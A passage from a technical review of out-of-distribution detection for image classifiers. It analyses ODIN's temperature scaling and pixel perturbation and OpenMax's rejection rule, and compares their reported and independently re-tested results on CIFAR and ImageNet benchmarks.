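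The proof replaces the score with T × (N − 1/score), which rises when the score rises and so ranks images in the same order. As T grows, this quantity approaches (N − 1) × U1. At T = 1000, it is 21.90 for the dog, where the limit is 22, and 11.98 for the unseen object, where the limit is 12. A threshold on the softmax score at a very high temperature is therefore equivalent to a threshold on U1.

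This explains why raising the temperature eventually stops making a difference. For the dog, the term U2/(2T) is 0.34 at T = 100 and 0.034 at T = 1000, both small compared with U1, which is 7.33. In their tests, Liang and colleagues saw little change above T = 100.

The case for a high temperature rests on experiments. Proposition 1 does not show that the limiting error is lower than the error at T = 1, and the (13, 12, 12, 0) example shows that this cannot be guaranteed for every image.

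### The maximum logit and LogitGap

If U1 determines the ranking, a detector can compute U1 directly from the logits, with no softmax or temperature. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) later introduced a similar score, the maximum-logit score, which is the largest logit. It beat the softmax score on datasets with hundreds of classes and on the task of finding unfamiliar objects in driving scenes.

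U1 and the maximum logit differ by the average of the other logits:

U1 = largest logit − average of the other logits

If that average were the same for every image, the two scores would rank images identically. In the first example, both scores are higher for the dog (7.33 and 10) than for the unseen object (4 and 6). The rankings can differ when the overall level of the logits varies. Adding 5 to all of the unseen object's logits gives (11, 7, 7, 7). Its U1 is still 4, and its softmax score is unchanged at every temperature, but its maximum logit is now higher than the dog's. The maximum logit uses the overall level, which softmax discards. This can help if known images produce higher logits for every class, but can hurt if the level varies for unrelated reasons.

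*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, by Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), proposes a score called LogitGap whose basic formula is the same as U1. (This is not the Liang who led the ODIN paper.) By Proposition 1, the score ranks images exactly as ODIN would with unchanged pixels and an unlimited temperature. Liang, Hou and colleagues tested CLIP, a much newer kind of network trained on images paired with text. They report that the average logit is often similar for known and unknown images, but known images have a higher top logit and lower logits elsewhere. This agrees with the pattern the ODIN paper reported eight years earlier.

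Liang, Hou and colleagues recommend averaging the lead over only the highest-ranked classes. With 1,000 classes, most logits belong to classes unrelated to the picture, and they found that the values of these logits overlap heavily between known and unknown images. Their default keeps the top 20% of classes, and on a 100-class version of ImageNet the results were fairly stable between 20% and 50%. A very high temperature gives every class equal weight, including the irrelevant ones, so this finding suggests that ODIN's high-temperature limit is not the best use of the logits when there are many classes. The number of classes in the average matters even in the four-class example. If the average covers only the closest rival, the dog's lead is 2 and the unseen object's is 4, which is again the wrong order.

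Liang, Hou and colleagues also state a theorem that LogitGap accepts no more out-of-distribution images than the softmax score does once the temperature exceeds 2(N − 1), which is 6 for four classes. However, their proof sketch links the two thresholds by a formula and does not require both detectors to accept the same share of known images. The guarantee fails under that requirement. For example, suppose every known image has the logits (6, 2, 2, 2) and every unknown one has (13, 12, 12, 0). Softmax at T = 7 separates them correctly, scoring known images 0.371 and unknown ones 0.346, but LogitGap scores them 4 and 5 and so ranks the unknown images higher.

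### Detection temperatures and calibration temperatures

The most common other use of temperature in machine learning is to calibrate a classifier's confidence, which is easy to confuse with its use in ODIN. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues used it this way in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). A classifier is calibrated if about 80% of the labels it gives with 80% probability are right, and likewise for other probabilities. Modern networks tend to be overconfident, and dividing the logits by a temperature somewhat above 1 brings their probabilities closer to their accuracy.

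Salehi and colleagues point out that calibration uses a much lower temperature than ODIN does. At T = 1000, ODIN's scores cannot be read as probabilities that the label is correct, and they are meaningful only in comparison with other images' scores. In the four-class example, the dog scores 0.25138, although the network might label such photos correctly nearly every time. With ten classes and a U1 of 10, the score would be about 0.101.

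Calibration chooses the temperature to make the probabilities match accuracy on images from the known classes, whereas ODIN chooses it to separate those images from others. A temperature that achieves one aim may not achieve the other. Even a mild temperature can change which of two images scores higher, as it does in the example when T goes from 1 to 2, but calibration does not choose the temperature for that effect.

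### Why moving the pixels could help

The second part of ODIN rests on another Taylor expansion. For a small enough ε, the log score changes by approximately the sum, over all pixel values, of each value's gradient times the distance it moves. ODIN moves each value by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, so every term in the sum is positive:

log score after the change ≈ log score before + ε × (sum of the absolute gradients)

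The sum in brackets is the L1 norm of the gradient. If an image had only three pixel values, with gradients of 3, −1 and 0.5, the norm would be 4.5. With ε = 0.001, the log score would rise by about 0.0045. A CIFAR-10 photo has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so tiny shifts in each value can add up to a noticeable change in the log score.

The step raises every image's score, so it helps only if the scores of in-distribution images rise more. Liang and colleagues found that this tended to happen. On their CIFAR-10 networks at T = 1000, in-distribution images had larger gradient norms than most out-of-distribution images. The difference also appeared among images that started with the same softmax score, so the step can separate images that temperature alone leaves tied. *Generalized ODIN* (2020), a modification of the method, starts from the same observation.

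Familiar images had larger gradients in particular trained networks, but no theorem guarantees this. The Taylor expansion shows only that a larger gradient produces a larger rise in the score. Liang and colleagues call for a better understanding of why familiar images have larger gradients. The expansion also becomes less accurate as ε grows, which they give as the likely reason that large perturbations made detection worse.

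At a high temperature, the two parts of ODIN combine into one simple expression. The log score is then approximately a constant plus a multiple of U1, so moving the pixels to raise the score is nearly the same as moving them to raise U1. ODIN's final ranking is therefore close to a ranking by

U1 + ε × (L1 norm of the gradient of U1)

Suppose a known and an unknown image both have a U1 of 8, with gradient norms of 3,000 and 1,000. With ε = 0.001, their values become 11 and 9, so the known image correctly ranks higher. But if the unknown image had a gradient norm of 5,000, its value would be 13 and it would wrongly rank higher. The temperature no longer appears in the expression because, at high temperatures, it shrinks the differences in log score and their gradients by the same factor. The perturbation size, ε, sets how much the gradient counts relative to the logits.

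### Training a network to fit the observation

*Learning ODIN* (Jevnisek and Avidan, 2022) measured the same pixel gradients on its own CIFAR-10 network. Known images were again well separated from unknown ones and also had a larger average lead, U1. These results support both patterns behind ODIN, although the unknown images came from LSUN, iSUN and TinyImageNet, which Liang and colleagues had also used.

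Jevnisek and Avidan then tried to strengthen the gradient pattern during training. They added a term called the Gradient Quotient to the usual training loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

Gradient Quotient = gradient norm of the correct class's probability / sum of the gradient norms of the other classes' probabilities

With the new term, the gradient norms of known images spread to much larger values, while those of images in most unknown collections changed little. The table shows ODIN's performance before and after the change, averaged over ten collections of unknown images. FPR is defined as in the ODIN paper, so lower is better.

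| Network | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 FPR | CIFAR-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified ResNet | 90.5% → 91.9% | 36.6% → 30.2% | 83.7% → 83.5% | 55.8% → 60.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 89.1% → 93.6% | 27.8% → 25.1% | 86.0% → 86.9% | 63.4% → 60.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 89.0% → 89.1% | 35.3% → 27.6% | 84.5% → 82.0% | 59.8% → 58.2% |

On CIFAR-10, all three networks improved on both measures, though ResNet-34's AUROC barely improved. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, only ResNet-18 improved on both. If ODIN works because known images have larger gradients, enlarging those gradients should help. The CIFAR-10 results fit that prediction better than the CIFAR-100 results do.

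Jevnisek and Avidan's explanation also has problems. They describe ODIN as thresholding the change in the score, but it thresholds the final score, which also depends on the original logits. And since training minimizes the loss, the printed formula would push the correct class's gradient down relative to the others, the opposite of their stated aim. The term is also very weak. The class probabilities always sum to 1, so the correct class's gradient is minus the sum of the others' and the quotient cannot exceed 1. With the weight of 0.000001 that they used, the term can add at most 0.000001 to the loss. The improvement on CIFAR-10 may be real, but the printed formula does not explain it, so the improvement is weak evidence about why ODIN performs as it does.

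### GradNorm and the direction of the gradient

Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, took inspiration from ODIN but used the size of a gradient as the score itself. Their method, GradNorm, does not change the image. Its loss is the difference between the predicted probabilities and a uniform distribution, and the gradient measures how strongly this loss changes with small changes to the network's weights. The best version uses only the last layer's weights, at T = 1. On networks trained on ImageNet, these gradients were larger for in-distribution images, and GradNorm detected unknown images better than ODIN did.

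That result depends on the loss, so it doesn't clearly confirm the observation behind ODIN. Huang and colleagues also tried a loss based on the network's predicted class, which is closer to the quantity that ODIN differentiates. With that loss, in-distribution images had *smaller* gradients than out-of-distribution images, and the two groups overlapped heavily.

The reversal follows largely from the temperature. For the predicted class, the L1 norm of the last layer's weight gradient is

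(2 / T) × (1 − softmax score) × (L1 norm of the features entering the layer)

At T = 1, the middle factor is 0.01 for an image with a score of 0.99 and 0.40 for an image with a score of 0.60. Images with high scores therefore tend to have small gradients, and most known images have high scores. At T = 1000, all scores are close to 1/N, so the middle factor is nearly the same for every image and no longer makes the gradients of high-scoring images smaller than those of other images.

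Pixel gradients contain a similar factor, because the influence of all the other classes on the log score adds up to 1 − score. Liang and colleagues held this factor constant by comparing images with equal scores. They reported larger gradients for in-distribution images at T = 1 as well, but only in that comparison, so Huang and colleagues' result does not contradict theirs. It does show that known images have larger gradients only for particular choices of loss, temperature and gradient.

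Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, questioned whether gradients improve detection. Huang and colleagues had shown that GradNorm's score is the product of the L1 norm of the features entering the last layer and the distance between the predicted probabilities and a uniform distribution. Both can be computed from a single forward pass, without gradients. On six pairings of three small datasets, Igoe and colleagues found that the distance alone had an average AUROC of 93.5%, compared with 90.6% for GradNorm. On ImageNet the feature norm helped, but multiplying it by a score computed directly from the logits worked better than GradNorm.

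Igoe and colleagues also note that an earlier gradient method relied on the opposite intuition, that an unfamiliar image should have a *larger* gradient because the network has more to learn from it. Researchers have offered plausible explanations for both directions, so plausibility is weak evidence for either. However, Igoe and colleagues' comparison uses gradients with respect to the weights. ODIN's pixel gradients do not reduce to two forward-pass quantities in the same way, because they depend on every layer between the image and the logits. The result is a reason to doubt that ODIN needs its backward pass, but it doesn't settle the question.

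### Lowering the score instead of raising it

Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report that a classifier's confidence falls more on out-of-distribution images than on in-distribution ones under the same perturbation, which looks like the reverse of ODIN's observation. Their detector, PRO, builds on this by changing the pixels to *lower* the score, repeating the step several times and keeping the lowest score it finds.

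The factor of 1 − score also explains at least part of this difference, because PRO uses ordinary softmax probabilities or related scores, and at T = 1 a known image with a score near 1 has a small gradient in either direction. Chen and colleagues instead argue that training flattens the score around familiar images. They prove a version of this for networks trained to resist deliberately altered images. If the average loss on known images stays below E even after the worst small change to the pixels, their average softmax score, assuming correct labels, stays above exp(−E). For example, a bound of 0.2 guarantees an average of at least about 0.82. The proof doesn't cover unknown images, so the claim that their scores fall further again rests on observation.

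Chen and colleagues found that the scores of known images changed least on the CIFAR-10 network and more on networks with more classes, which made PRO less effective. The pattern behind ODIN also depends on the network.

Their work also suggests that raising the score is likely to fail when an unseen image resembles a known class. If the network is already confident about a known image, that image's score has little room to rise at ordinary temperatures, while the unseen image's score can still increase. Chen and colleagues give this as the reason that ODIN often does worse than the plain softmax score on near out-of-distribution images. For example, if a network classifies an unseen wolf as a dog, the pixel changes that raise the score make the wolf look more like a dog to the network.

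## What the authors' own experiments found

Both papers compared their method with a threshold on the softmax score and reported clear gains, but they used very different networks and tested their detectors on rejecting very different images.

### OpenMax on ImageNet

Bendale and Boult took a trained AlexNet from Caffe, a software package for neural networks, and replaced its softmax step with OpenMax. Their test set had 80,000 images:

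- 50,000 validation photos from the 2012 ImageNet competition, covering the 1,000 classes in AlexNet's training data
- 15,000 photos from about 360 classes that the competition used in 2010 but not in 2012
- 15,000 fooling images, 15 for each of the 1,000 classes

The competition's organizers had dropped the 360 classes for practical reasons. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), they removed classes such as "New Zealand beach" because the object's location in the picture is hard to mark, and later replaced 90 classes with dog breeds. Since the known and unseen classes both come from ImageNet, a detector can rely less on differences in camera or cropping than it could with two unrelated collections.

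Nguyen and colleagues made the fooling images to deceive an AlexNet that also came from Caffe. The images predate OpenMax, so the test measures how well OpenMax rejects images designed to fool softmax.

OpenMax made the right decision on 3,450 more images than the softmax score with its best threshold, and on 9,847 more than the plain network, which rejects nothing. Bendale and Boult report these gains as 4.3% and 12.3%, which are shares of the 80,000 test images. The plain network, AlexNet, labels about 57.1% of the validation photos correctly, or about 28,550, so it is right on about 36% of the whole test set, and OpenMax is right on about 48%.

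These totals don't show which images OpenMax rejected. If it labeled no more known photos correctly than the plain network did, it must have rejected at least 9,847 of the 30,000 unseen and fooling images. Those 9,847 could all have been fooling images.

### How the F-measure counts rejected images

OpenMax reached an F-measure of 0.595. For comparison, Bendale and Boult also trained a 1-vs-set machine, a linear open-set classifier from Scheirer and colleagues' 2013 paper, on AlexNet's logits. It reached only 0.407. That is a weak rival, because the plain network does better without rejecting anything. It has 28,550 true positives, 21,450 false positives (mislabelled known photos) and 30,000 false negatives (accepted unseen and fooling images), so its F-measure is

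57,100 / (57,100 + 21,450 + 30,000) = 0.526

The definitions of false positives and false negatives leave unclear how to count a known photo that OpenMax rejects. Counting it as an error is hard to reconcile with the reported results. OpenMax would make about 28,550 + 9,847 = 38,397 correct decisions, leaving 41,603 errors. An F-measure of 0.595 would then require about 30,600 correctly labelled photos, 2,000 more than AlexNet gets right. This is unlikely because OpenMax is designed to reject images, not to correct labels. Either rejected known photos don't count as errors, or the two results come from different calculations.

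If rejecting a known photo that would otherwise be mislabeled doesn't count as an error, a system can raise its F-measure by rejecting such photos. A system that rejected exactly the 21,450 known photos that AlexNet gets wrong and accepted all 30,000 unseen and fooling images would have an F-measure of 57,100 / 87,100, or 0.656. That is higher than OpenMax's, although the system would catch none of the unknown images. *OpenAUC* (2022) proves a similar result for a version of the F-measure that is common in open-set research. For any system, there is another that scores equally well and accepts every unknown image.

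OpenMax does seem to gain something by rejecting photos that AlexNet mislabels. Bendale and Boult noticed that it often does this, especially when a photo contains several objects. One photo officially labeled "agama", a kind of lizard, also contains a jeep. Its activation vector was far from the mean for agamas, and the leading class was jeep, with a probability of only 0.26. When the researchers cropped out the two objects separately, OpenMax accepted one crop as a jeep and the other as an agama. Rejecting a confusing photo can be useful, but it is different from recognizing that an object belongs to no known class.

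Dhamija, Günther and Boult later proposed the open-set classification rate curve, which measures the two skills separately (*Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, 2018). For each rejection threshold, it plots the share of known images that the system accepts and labels correctly against the share of unknown images that it accepts. The imaginary system above would get 57.1% on the first axis and 100% on the second, making its failure to reject unknown images obvious. *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (2022) prefers the same curve and describes a related F-measure as counter-intuitive for open-set tests.

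### Fooling images and real unseen classes

Bendale and Boult also plotted the rejection of fooling images and of unseen classes separately, and found that "fooling rejection is much stronger than open set rejection". They attribute this to the similarity between some dropped classes and the known ones, as with the subway train that OpenMax accepted as a streetcar.

OpenMax detects fooling images more easily than photos of unseen classes because the search that produces fooling images doesn't match their full activation vectors to those of real objects. The search can even raise the baseball probability by lowering the other logits, which moves the vector farther from the mean for real baseballs. A photo of a subway train is harder to detect because it activates the streetcar class and related classes for much the same reasons as a streetcar does.

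OpenMax also rejects some photos of known classes that softmax classifies correctly. AlexNet correctly labelled one photo as a gyromitra, a kind of mushroom, with a softmax probability of 0.9991, but OpenMax rejected it as unknown. Single photos like these show what kinds of error occur but not how often.

OpenMax's advantage was smaller on the 15,000 photos of dropped classes, which are the relevant part of the test for detecting unfamiliar objects in ordinary photos. *COSTARR* (2025) concludes that OpenMax did not do much better in experiments than a good ordinary classifier.

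### Tail size, α and distance

Bendale and Boult tried tail sizes of 10, 20, 25, 30, 40 and 50. Larger tails made OpenMax reject more fooling images and more images of unseen classes, but also more photos of known classes. This is because a larger tail includes training images that are closer to the class mean, so the Weibull curve starts to rise at a shorter distance and OpenMax treats more images as outliers. A tail size of 20 gave the best F-measure.

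The best value of α, the number of top-ranked classes that OpenMax revises, was 10. Lower values reduced the F-measure, and higher ones hardly changed it. Bendale and Boult suggest that classes below the top ten have logits too small to matter. The rank weights may also help explain this pattern, because α limits how much the top-ranked class's logit can be reduced. By the paper's formula, the maximum reduction is 80% at α = 5, 90% at α = 10 and 95% at α = 20, so most of the increase occurs at low values of α.

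The choice of distance mattered little. The mixture of Euclidean and cosine distance did best, Euclidean distance alone did almost as well, and cosine distance alone was only slightly worse. The result for cosine distance is mildly surprising because it lacks the bounded region that Theorem 1 requires. The theorem's guarantee made little practical difference, at least on these images.

The researchers chose the settings using held-out photos of known classes and a sample of photos of unseen classes. They did not use fooling images to set the rejection threshold.

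### ODIN on small photographs

Liang and colleagues worked with much smaller images. They trained a 100-layer DenseNet and a 28-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose photos measure 32 × 32 pixels. The networks mislabelled 4% to 5% of CIFAR-10 test photos and 20% to 22% of CIFAR-100 ones. An appendix adds a 40-layer Wide ResNet.

The out-of-distribution images came from other collections:

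- TinyImageNet, with 10,000 test photos of 200 kinds of object
- LSUN, with 10,000 photos of ten kinds of scene
- iSUN, with 8,925 photos of scenes
- two sets of random noise, with 10,000 images each

To fit the photos in TinyImageNet and LSUN to the networks' input size, the researchers made two versions of each collection, one by cutting a random 32 × 32 patch out of each photo and the other by shrinking the whole photo. For iSUN, they made only the shrunken version. For each pair of collections, they chose the temperature and the perturbation size using 1,000 images from the same out-of-distribution collection they then tested on.

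The table shows a selection of results, with the softmax score before each arrow and ODIN after it. A lower FPR is better.

| Network | Trained on | Out-of-distribution images | FPR at 95% TPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7% → 4.3% | 95.3% → 99.1% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 67.8% → 17.3% | 83.0% → 97.1% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, resized | 82.2% → 44.3% | 70.4% → 90.7% |
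| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 95.4% → 0.2% | 81.8% → 99.6% |
| Wide ResNet, 28 layers | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 38.9% → 23.4% | 92.9% → 94.2% |
| Wide ResNet, 28 layers | CIFAR-100 | iSUN | 82.7% → 57.3% | 72.8% → 85.6% |
| Wide ResNet, 40 layers | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, resized | 62.3% → 49.1% | 79.3% → 81.6% |

ODIN improved both measures in all 28 pairings in the paper's main results. The first row, which Liang and colleagues quote in their abstract, is among the best. Among the networks trained on CIFAR-10, the average FPR over the five sets of photos fell from 37% to 6% for the DenseNet, from 39% to 22% for the 28-layer Wide ResNet, and from 52% to 37% for the 40-layer one. Both Wide ResNets label CIFAR-10 photos slightly more accurately than the DenseNet, so ODIN did not work better with the more accurate classifiers.

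The noise result shows how far FPR and AUROC can diverge. With the softmax score, the threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-100 photos also accepted 95.4% of the noise images, which is the FPR. The AUROC was still 82%, meaning that a random CIFAR-100 photo outscored a random noise image 82% of the time. With ODIN, nearly all the photos scored higher than the noise images, and the FPR fell to almost zero.

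One measure, the area under the precision-recall curve with in-distribution images as positives, did not always improve. For the 28-layer Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, it fell from 89.7% to 89.0% on resized TinyImageNet and from 91.7% to 91.2% on iSUN. This suggests that ODIN caught more unknown photos overall but gave some of them scores as high as those of the most typical known ones. The drops are small, and Liang and colleagues do not report how much results vary when the same network is retrained.

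Like OpenMax, ODIN tends to reject photos of known classes that the network gets wrong. With a threshold that accepted 80% of CIFAR-10 photos, the DenseNet was right on about 98.5% of the accepted photos and 82% of the rejected ones, so the rejected photos contained about three quarters of its mistakes. Some of ODIN's false alarms are useful warnings that the network's label may be wrong.

### Temperature and pixel changes separately

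Liang and colleagues found that raising the temperature and changing the pixels each helped alone, and that combining them usually worked best. They show this mostly in graphs, but one of their tables allows a numerical comparison. They tuned the settings on one out-of-distribution collection at a time and applied them to the others. Tuning on cropped LSUN gave T = 1000 and ε = 0, which leaves the pixels unchanged, while tuning on the other collections gave T = 1000 and ε = 0.0014. The table compares the FPR for the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10.

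| Out-of-distribution images | Softmax score | High temperature only | High temperature and pixel changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 40.7% | 14.9% | 7.5% |
| LSUN, cropped | 39.3% | 8.1% | 13.8% |
| LSUN, resized | 33.6% | 10.4% | 4.8% |
| iSUN | 37.2% | 12.6% | 6.3% |

Temperature accounts for most of the improvement. On resized TinyImageNet, it lowered the FPR by about 26 percentage points. Changing the pixels lowered it by another 7, which halved the number of unknown photos still wrongly accepted. On cropped LSUN, however, changing the pixels made detection worse, so the larger gradients of familiar images are not a reliable signal for every collection.

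On CIFAR-100, tuning gave T = 1 for the DenseNet on both kinds of noise images, so the temperature had no effect. The fall from 95.4% to 0.2% in the earlier table therefore came entirely from the pixel changes. The contribution of each part depends on the images, and it would probably also have been different if the researchers had added the pixel changes before the temperature.

### Unseen classes from the same collection

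ODIN's results are weakest for unseen classes that resemble the known ones. Liang and colleagues randomly divided CIFAR-100 into 80 classes for training (CIFAR-80) and 20 classes to detect (CIFAR-20), so all the photos share the same source, size and style and differ only in class.

The researchers measured how much two sets of images differ by computing the maximum mean discrepancy from their pixel values. This statistic is close to zero when the sets have the same distribution and grows as their distributions diverge. The table gives the DenseNet's results and the discrepancy from CIFAR-80.

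| Out-of-distribution images | Discrepancy | FPR, softmax score | FPR, ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN, cropped | 0.43 | 67.1% | 20.9% |
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 0.40 | 72.9% | 22.7% |
| LSUN, resized | 0.120 | 84.9% | 45.9% |
| iSUN, resized | 0.116 | 86.1% | 50.2% |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 0.095 | 84.4% | 46.3% |
| CIFAR-20 | 0.057 | 84.1% | 81.1% |

On CIFAR-20, ODIN only lowered the FPR from 84.1% to 81.1% and raised the AUROC from 76.6% to 77.8%. The two Wide ResNets did about as badly, with FPRs of 78.3% and 78.4%. Liang and colleagues conclude that detection gets harder as the two sets of images become more alike.

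That explanation is incomplete, because the softmax score performed about as well on CIFAR-20 as on resized TinyImageNet, with an FPR of about 84% and an AUROC of about 77% on both. ODIN roughly halved the FPR on TinyImageNet but barely changed it on CIFAR-20, so its advantage over the softmax score nearly disappeared when the photos came from the same collection. One plausible reason is that ODIN responds partly to differences in source or processing, including traces left by resizing, as well as to unfamiliar objects.

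The chosen settings also suggest that ODIN's adjustments helped little. For CIFAR-20, tuning selected T = 1 on all three networks, from ten candidate temperatures up to 1000. The perturbation for the DenseNet was 0.0002, about a twentieth of one brightness level, so its ODIN score was almost the same as the plain softmax score.

Liang and colleagues illustrate the problem with an apple from CIFAR-80 and a red pepper from CIFAR-20. The DenseNet produced similar logits for both, with the second and third highest close to the first. On CIFAR-10, the dog differed from an unfamiliar image because its highest logit led the others by uneven amounts, but this pattern did not separate the apple from the pepper.

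Another appendix uses CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as each other's out-of-distribution images. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN lowered the FPR on CIFAR-100 from 57.1% to 47.2%. In the other direction, the FPR fell only from 81.8% to 81.4%. The AUROC rose by less than one percentage point in both cases.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the second task is harder because the network is less accurate on CIFAR-100, at about 77% compared with 95% on CIFAR-10. Lower accuracy may explain why the softmax score does worse there, but it doesn't explain why ODIN adds so little, since in the main results ODIN lowered the FPR of a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 by 50 percentage points on cropped TinyImageNet. Later results for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 are no better. *RankOOD* (2025) lists an FPR of 58.9% for the softmax score, 60.2% for OpenMax and 60.6% for ODIN. These figures use OpenOOD's definition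 of FPR, so they can't be compared with those from the ODIN paper.

### Why the two papers don't rank the methods

The papers have no network, test set or main metric in common, and Liang and colleagues did not test OpenMax. An F-measure of 0.595 cannot be converted into an FPR, because it also depends on how many known photos AlexNet labels correctly and on the mix of images in the test. OpenMax's F-measure would probably have been higher if Bendale and Boult had used 30,000 fooling images and no photos of unseen classes.

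The two methods can't be ranked by their gains over the softmax score. ODIN's gain ranges from 98 percentage points on noise to less than one on CIFAR-10 photos, even with the same measure and networks trained on the same collection. OpenMax's gain of 4.3 points in accuracy on ImageNet could be a better or worse result than either.

Within their limits, the experiments support both papers' claim that modifying the output of a trained network can catch images that a softmax threshold misses. The OpenMax test used more realistic unseen classes, taken from the same source as the known ones, but half of the images to reject were artificial. Nearly all the large gains in the ODIN tests came from photos from a different source or from noise, though these tests covered more networks and image collections.

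*Mining the Shadows* (2026) compares OpenMax and ODIN on the same networks and images. Across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class version of ImageNet, the average AUROC was 81.4% for OpenMax, 81.0% for ODIN and 83.9% for the plain softmax score.

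## Independent re-tests under common rules

The two original papers reported gains on networks, test images and settings that each team had chosen. Later researchers ran many detectors on the same networks and images and fixed in advance how to choose each detector's settings.

### Tuning on one collection and testing on another

Many detectors need a sample of unknown images to set the rejection threshold. If the test images come from the same collection as that sample, a detector can do well by learning what is peculiar to the collection. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, tried to prevent this with a procedure called OD-test, which uses three collections at a time:

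- a source collection, which supplies the known images and trains the network
- a tuning collection, which supplies unknown images for choosing the detector's settings
- a target collection, which supplies different unknown images for the test

For example, a network could learn the classes of CIFAR-10, its detector could use handwritten digits to set the threshold, and the test could use pictures of clothing. The researchers tested every compatible combination of seven image collections and two kinds of random noise, for a total of 308 experiments per method. They measured accuracy with known and unknown images weighted equally, so random guessing scores 50%.

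A test with an ordinary classifier showed why the third collection matters. The classifier was trained to tell source images from tuning images. It was almost perfect on those two collections, but its average accuracy fell to 68% on a third.

A detector with a single threshold can fail in the same way. Suppose known images score between 0.8 and 1, digits between 0.2 and 0.4, and unfamiliar photos between 0.65 and 0.75. A threshold of 0.6 separates the known images from the digits perfectly, but it accepts every unfamiliar photo. Its accuracy on known images and unfamiliar photos is 50%, yet the AUROC is 100% because every known image outscores every unfamiliar photo. OD-test's accuracy is therefore a stricter measure than AUROC, and the two should not be compared.

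ODIN did best on the larger images, where the methods' average accuracies ranged from 60% to 78%. On small images such as handwritten digits, a classifier that used only the pixel-by-pixel distance to the nearest training images did at least as well as the other methods.

Most methods did much worse when the source was CIFAR-100 rather than CIFAR-10, although the two collections have the same number of images and the same image size. Shafaei and colleagues suggest that ODIN does worse with more classes because, like the softmax score, it depends on the strongest class prediction.

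OpenMax did worse than ODIN on the larger images, though the test did not use OpenMax's own rejection rule. Instead, the researchers trained a linear classifier on all of OpenMax's output probabilities, including the one for "unknown", to separate source images from tuning images. This classifier has many more adjustable parameters than a single threshold. Shafaei and colleagues found that methods with more adjustable parameters were the most likely to look better with two collections than with three, so OpenMax's result may partly reflect the added classifier.

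### OpenOOD's near and far images

OpenOOD v1.5 has become the usual reference for comparing detectors. For it, Zhang and colleagues tested about 40 methods on networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the full 1,000-class ImageNet (ImageNet-1K) and a 200-class subset (ImageNet-200). They used ResNet-18 networks for the three smaller datasets and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K. They trained each network three times and averaged the results, except on ImageNet-1K.

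Each detector's settings are chosen on separate images of unknown classes that do not appear in the test. This rule is less strict than OD-test's, because the tuning images can come from the same dataset as some of the test images. For the CIFAR networks, the tuning images come from 20 TinyImageNet classes, and the test includes the remaining TinyImageNet classes.

The unknown images fall into two groups, near and far. For CIFAR-10, the near images are photos of other objects, from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and the far images are digits, textures and scenes. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied to divide the unknown images by content in this way, so Zhang and colleagues grouped its test collections by how difficult they were for detectors. The near images for ImageNet are therefore harder by construction, but the grouping does not determine how the detectors rank within each group.

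The table gives AUROC in percent, with the result for near images before the slash and the result for far images after it. It also includes the maximum-logit score and two later detectors, KNN and ReAct. KNN measures the distance from an image's features to those of nearby training images. ReAct caps unusually large feature values before the network computes its logits.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
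|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 88.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| OpenMax | 87.6 / 89.6 | 76.4 / 79.5 | 80.3 / 90.2 | 74.8 / 89.3 |
| ODIN | 82.9 / 88.0 | 79.9 / 79.3 | 80.3 / 91.7 | 74.8 / 89.5 |
| Maximum logit | 87.5 / 91.1 | 81.1 / 79.7 | 82.9 / 91.1 | 76.5 / 89.6 |
| KNN | 90.6 / 93.0 | 80.2 / 82.4 | 81.6 / 93.2 | 71.1 / 90.2 |
| ReAct | 87.1 / 90.4 | 80.8 / 80.4 | 81.9 / 92.3 | 77.4 / 93.7 |

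On near images, the softmax score does better than both OpenMax and ODIN on all four benchmarks. On far images, both methods do worse than softmax on CIFAR-10 but better on the other three. Their largest gains are on ImageNet-1K, about four percentage points each.

Some of these differences are too small to matter. OpenMax's lead on far images for ImageNet-200 is 0.07 points, less than the variation between training runs. ODIN's deficit on near images for CIFAR-10 is 5 points, well beyond that variation. The ImageNet-1K scores come from a single network, so the variation between runs can't be estimated from them.

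With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and CIFAR-100 photos as the unknown images, Liang and colleagues reported a slightly higher AUROC for ODIN than for the softmax score. On OpenOOD's networks, ODIN lowers the AUROC for the same pair from 87.2% to 82.2%. Liang and colleagues used a different network, a DenseNet, and tuned ODIN on images from the collection they tested. OpenOOD also leaves out the resized TinyImageNet and LSUN photos, on which ODIN had done well, because they contain obvious artifacts.

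Two simpler methods do better than ODIN in most of these tests. The maximum logit beats ODIN and OpenMax in seven of the eight columns each, counting near and far results. Dividing the logits by an ordinary calibration temperature improves on the plain softmax score in all eight. It also beats ODIN on near images on every benchmark, but ODIN is better on far images on every benchmark except CIFAR-10. So a mild temperature keeps some of ODIN's benefit without its losses on near images.

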